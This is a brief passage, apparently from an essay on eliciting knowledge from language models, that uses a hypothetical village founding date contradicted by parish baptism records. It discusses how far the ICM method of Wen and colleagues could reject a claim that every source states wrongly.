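The blog experiment shows that a model can sometimes reach a correct answer that nobody wrote down, because other text contains evidence for it. A model might also be able to do this when every source gets a claim wrong. Suppose every article says a village was founded in 1850, but parish records in the training text mention baptisms there in 1790. No source states the right period, so counting how often each founding date appears would favour 1850. Asking a second model would help only if it had drawn a different conclusion from similar text.

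A method that checked claims against their consequences could reject the false founding date of 1850. ICM's explicit rules can't, because they compare only answers to the same question. Its predictability score might reject the date if the model connected the baptisms with the founding, but Wen and colleagues didn't test such cases. And if the training text contained no baptism records or other evidence against 1850, the false date would be consistent with all of it.
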